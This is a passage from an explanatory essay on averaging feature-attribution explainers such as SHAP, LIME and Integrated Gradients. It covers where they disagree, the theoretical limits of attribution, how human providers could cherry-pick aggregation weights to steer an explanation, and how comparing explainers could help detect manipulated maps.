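On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists share at least three and random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was worse on the news sentences, where most pairs had a signed rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 for single pixels.

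In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and chose which one to rely on when they saw disagreement. They chose SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition.

Fourteen participants had seen explainers disagree in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favorite algorithm, five described no way to resolve the disagreement ("no clear answer to me"), and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. The paper doesn't list averaging among the strategies, but averaging would at least treat every case the same way, which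 picking a favorite doesn't guarantee.

### A faithful member that disappears

Suppose a model has three features, we know the true map, and one of three explainers gets it exactly right.

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Explainer A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Explainer B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Explainer C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
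| Mean of the three | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The mean's error of 0.20 is below the explainers' average error of 0.31, as the error formula guarantees. Yet the mean ranks feature 3, the least important, first, while a user who saw only explainer A would have made no mistake. Switching to the median, the product or the average rank wouldn't help, since they all rank feature 3 first too, as does AGG-Var with the constant its inventors used.

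The difference between 0.31 and 0.20 is the spread of the maps around their mean. A provider can compute it without knowing the true map, but a user who receives only the mean cannot. Three explainers that all returned (0.30, 0.27, 0.43) would produce the same published map, but their spread would be zero.

A user who saw all three maps would know that feature 3's score ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 and that any conclusion about it depends on which explainer the user trusts. The user still wouldn't know which map is right. If the true map were (0.15, 0.25, 0.60), explainer A would be the outlier, and including its map would pull the mean away from the two good ones.

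Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, ran into this problem with a model that predicts loan defaults. They rescaled SHAP and LIME scores, averaged them and passed the top four features to a language model, which wrote an explanation. They had expected averaging to suppress errors specific to one method. The SHAP and LIME top-ten lists shared eight features, while two random lists drawn from the model's 17 inputs would share about six. The two methods' rankings of those eight agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43 and a p-value of 0.18. That correlation would result if the methods ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way.

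SHAP and LIME gave some support for which features belong on the list but little for their order, which determined the four features the language model received. In one audited case, the language model's text also described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it.

### Agreement through a shared flaw

In the three-feature example, explainers B and C agree closely and are both wrong. Agreement is good evidence only if explainers tend to make different mistakes. If five explainers each identify the top feature correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five fail on the same inputs, the majority is right 70% of the time, so the other four increase confidence without improving accuracy.

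*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) combines explanations written by language models and defends majority consensus among them. It argues that the region where the consensus is wrong shrinks as more independent explanations are added. This argument relies on the explanations' errors being independent, so it doesn't carry over to explainers that share most of their computation.

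Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to random weights, and a user could easily mistake this for reliability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) revealed the insensitivity by randomizing a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and resembled the output of an edge detector.

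In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorized the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize digits.

AGG-Mean averages three maps, one of them from Guided Backpropagation. To estimate roughly how unchanged maps affect the average, suppose the three maps have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If randomizing the weights completely changes two maps and leaves the third unchanged, the averages before and after still correlate at 1/3. If only one map changes, the correlation is 2/3.

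LRP may add to the problem. Adebayo and colleagues note that one version of it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms. After they randomized several blocks of a network, its gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of a bird. The equivalence is only approximate for AGG-Mean, because VGG-16 has bias terms and other versions of LRP exist. But where LRP and Guided Backpropagation highlight the same outline, both may reflect the input image rather than how the network reached its output.

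The bird's outline survived only in the size of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Dropping the signs before averaging keeps scores from canceling, but it also removes the clearest indication that something is wrong. A defender can run the weight test on every candidate member and on the finished aggregate. The test needs no true map, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights.

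Explainers may also agree because developers trained the model to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training, to spare users confusing results rather than to deceive them. Still, agreement is weaker evidence when developers have trained for it.

Agreement between explainers can still carry information. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranks a language model's neurons instead of input features, and tests each ranking by removing the lowest-ranked neurons, which should do little harm. On four of five models, the average of the LRP and Integrated Gradients rankings did the least harm of the methods compared. On one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 830 with LRP alone and 66 with the average. Shuffling the Integrated Gradients ranking before averaging raised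 perplexity from 66 to 119, so the agreement between the two rankings mattered, but most of the improvement over LRP alone remained without it.

### Explainers that measure different things

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that two explainers can disagree even when both are exactly right. They prove that eight common explainers all fit a linear model to the network's behavior around the input. The explainers differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the fit. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad add small noise to the input, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input toward zero, and LIME, SHAP and Occlusion switch features off.

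For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad return the weights wᵢ. The others return wᵢxᵢ, each feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Suppose a loan model is f = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is income in thousands, and an applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 6. The gradient is (3, 1), which gives x₁ 75% of the total attribution. Integrated Gradients returns (3, 6), which gives x₁ 33%. Both are accurate, since raising x₁ by one unit changes the output three times as much as raising x₂ by one unit, and income contributes twice as much as x₁ to this applicant's score.

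The average gives the first feature 54% and income 46%. It's hard to say what these numbers measure. They also depend on the unit used for income. If the bank records income in single dollars, the model becomes f = 3x₁ + 0.001x₂ and makes the same decisions. Integrated Gradients still gives the first feature 33%, but the gradient now gives it almost 100%, and the average rises to 67%.

This explains much of the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' tabular data. Gradient saliency agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues found the same split on a network that predicts life expectancy. When they replaced unimportant features with zeros, the explainers that return contributions did best. When they added noise instead, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad did best.

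Han and colleagues prove that an explanation with a small error in one neighborhood of the input always has a large error in some other neighborhood, unless the model is nearly linear. Averaging doesn't avoid this, because an average of linear models is still linear. It makes more sense to average explainers that estimate the same quantity, such as several runs of SHAP, than explainers that estimate different quantities. AGG-Mean does the latter by combining the gradient with LRP, which can resemble gradient times input, and with Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't fit Han and colleagues' framework.

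*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

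A model with one feature might output 0.5 at both the baseline, 0, and the input, 1. Every complete explainer must then give the feature a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the output near the input could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat. The theorem extends this to many features and any score. If the class of models is rich enough to include ordinary piecewise linear functions, then for any score and any way the output could respond to small changes in a feature, some model responds that way and gets that score for the feature from every complete and linear explainer with the same baseline.

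All of these explainers can therefore give misleading explanations of the same model, even without an attack. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may both give a feature a score of zero when small changes in it still affect the output. A weighted average of complete and linear explainers, without rescaling, is also complete and linear, so the theorem applies to it too.

The result concerns what a model could do, and the problem might be less severe in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on tabular data and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing.

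Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient does reveal whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. In the one-feature example, a user who saw a gradient of 10 and an Integrated Gradients score of 0 could tell that the output is sensitive here but no different from the baseline. The user could not learn either fact from the average of the two scores, 5. When a user has a definite question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the model many times and recording what happens.

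*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single explanation of one input reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. The paper argues that users need more than one such explanation. Averaging combines several explanations but gives users only the combined result.

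### Choosing members and weights to suit

Disagreement also gives the provider of an explanation, such as a bank, a range of results to pick from. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) describe three ways to exploit that range without changing the model or the data: switching to another explainer, changing its settings, or rerunning a randomized one until it gives a convenient result. They ran ten algorithms to find out what a rejected credit applicant would have to change. One found nothing, and the others differed so widely that any feature could appear in the explanation. Each explanation was technically correct, so an applicant who checked it would find no error.

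They also list motives other than hiding discrimination. A manufacturer could choose the explanation that attributes an accident to the driver, and a clinic could choose the one that supports an expensive treatment.

Averaging limits how much a provider can gain by rerunning an explainer until it gives a preferred result, because the mean of ten LIME runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. But it also lets the provider choose which explainers to include, how to weight and rescale their outputs, and which rule to combine them with. *MESD*, for example, lets the user specify the weights. From ten explainers, a provider can form 1,013 sets of two or more, and four combining rules bring the total to 4,052 possible aggregates before any weights are adjusted.

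In the three-feature example, suppose feature 1 is a sensitive attribute. The provider gives weight w to explainer A, the faithful one, and splits the remaining weight equally between B and C.

| Weight on explainer A | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Position of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | last |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | last |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | second |
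| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | first |

The sensitive feature can take any position, and the published map doesn't show which weight produced it. A provider who only wanted a low score for feature 1 could use explainer C alone, which gives it 0.10. A weighted average can't go below the lowest score it combines, so averaging wouldn't let the provider push the score any lower. But a result computed from three explainers looks more neutral than one from a hand-picked explainer.

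Averaging can also create a ranking that none of the explainers produced. The maps (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) put different features first, but their mean, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), puts the middle one first. A provider who wants a harmless feature at the top may therefore need only two explainers that rank different sensitive features first and the harmless one second.

### Publishing the members and fixing the recipe

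The simplest remedy is to publish the individual scores beside the average. *Beyond single-model XAI* has a suitable chart, though its scores come from explanations of three different models. For each feature, the chart shows the three scores, a line for their range and a star for the combined value. In the three-feature example, feature 2 would have a line from 0.2 to 0.3, and the other two features would have lines five times as long.

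In Krishna and colleagues' user study, participants who saw disagreeing explanations side by side often chose between them by reputation or intuition. Choosing by intuition would help an attacker, who can aim for a map that looks plausible. The individual explanations are probably more useful to an auditor who can investigate further than to a loan applicant who has to pick one.

A provider could also publish a measure of disagreement for each input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes averaging the rank correlation between every pair of explanations from models that make equivalent predictions. It presents this as a heuristic without formal guarantees. The same formula gives −0.33 for explainers A, B and C, which would be a sign to users not to rely on their mean. However, the score can't detect a shared flaw, so B and C alone would score 0.87 even if both were flawed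 in the same way.

Neither display prevents a provider from choosing convenient members. Goethals and colleagues want governments to decide which method to use in each situation, giving the people affected a say, and want independent auditors. Until then, they would require providers to disclose the explainer and its settings, though they admit this would leave some room for manipulation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For an average, a provider would have to report those assumptions for every member, along with the weights, the rescaling and the combining rule.

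A provider that discloses its recipe only after the fact can still try all 4,052 aggregates and disclose the best one. To prevent this, someone other than the provider would have to fix the recipe before seeing any results. But an attacker can optimize against a public recipe. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring the provider to hand over the model before the regulator reveals the recipe. The provider then couldn't train the model against that exact recipe, although later attacks on inputs could still target it.

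Whoever sets the rule for combining explanations needs evidence for choosing it. One way to get that evidence is to compare rules on artificial data where the relevant features are known, as *WISCA* does. In each of its six datasets, the outcome is computed from three or four features, and another 6 to 72 are irrelevant. The paper reports that its weighted consensus consistently matched the most reliable single explainer. That is useful when nobody knows beforehand which explainer is best, but it's a weaker result than beating it. The test also assumes that each trained model relies on the features that generated the data, and a model may not.

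### Disagreement as a warning sign

If an attacker changes one explainer's map but not the others, the explainers will start to disagree, and a defender could treat this as a warning. This would work because attacks on one explainer transfer poorly to others, which is also why Zhang and colleagues suggested an ensemble. Comparing the maps would reveal conflicts, such as those between MASK and RTS in their experiments, that averaging would hide.

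The alarm needs a record of normal disagreement, because explainers also disagree on untouched inputs. A defender could measure the agreement between members on many trusted inputs, then flag any new input whose agreement score would fall in the lowest 1% of that record. A bank with 10,000 honest applications would then investigate about 100 of them unnecessarily. If the owner has manipulated the model itself, the auditor may have no trusted record for comparison unless they have an earlier version of the model.

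An attacker who knows that defenders check for low agreement can aim for maps that agree. Noppel's joint backdoor, which forced nearly the same square into three explainers' maps, would have passed such a check. But saliency normally produces scattered bright points and Grad-CAM produces smooth regions, so near-identical maps from the two are suspicious. A defender should flag unusually high as well as unusually low agreement, after first checking whether the developers trained the model to make its explainers agree. An attacker would then have to reproduce the normal pattern of disagreement by matching a separate plausible target for each explainer instead of one target for their average.
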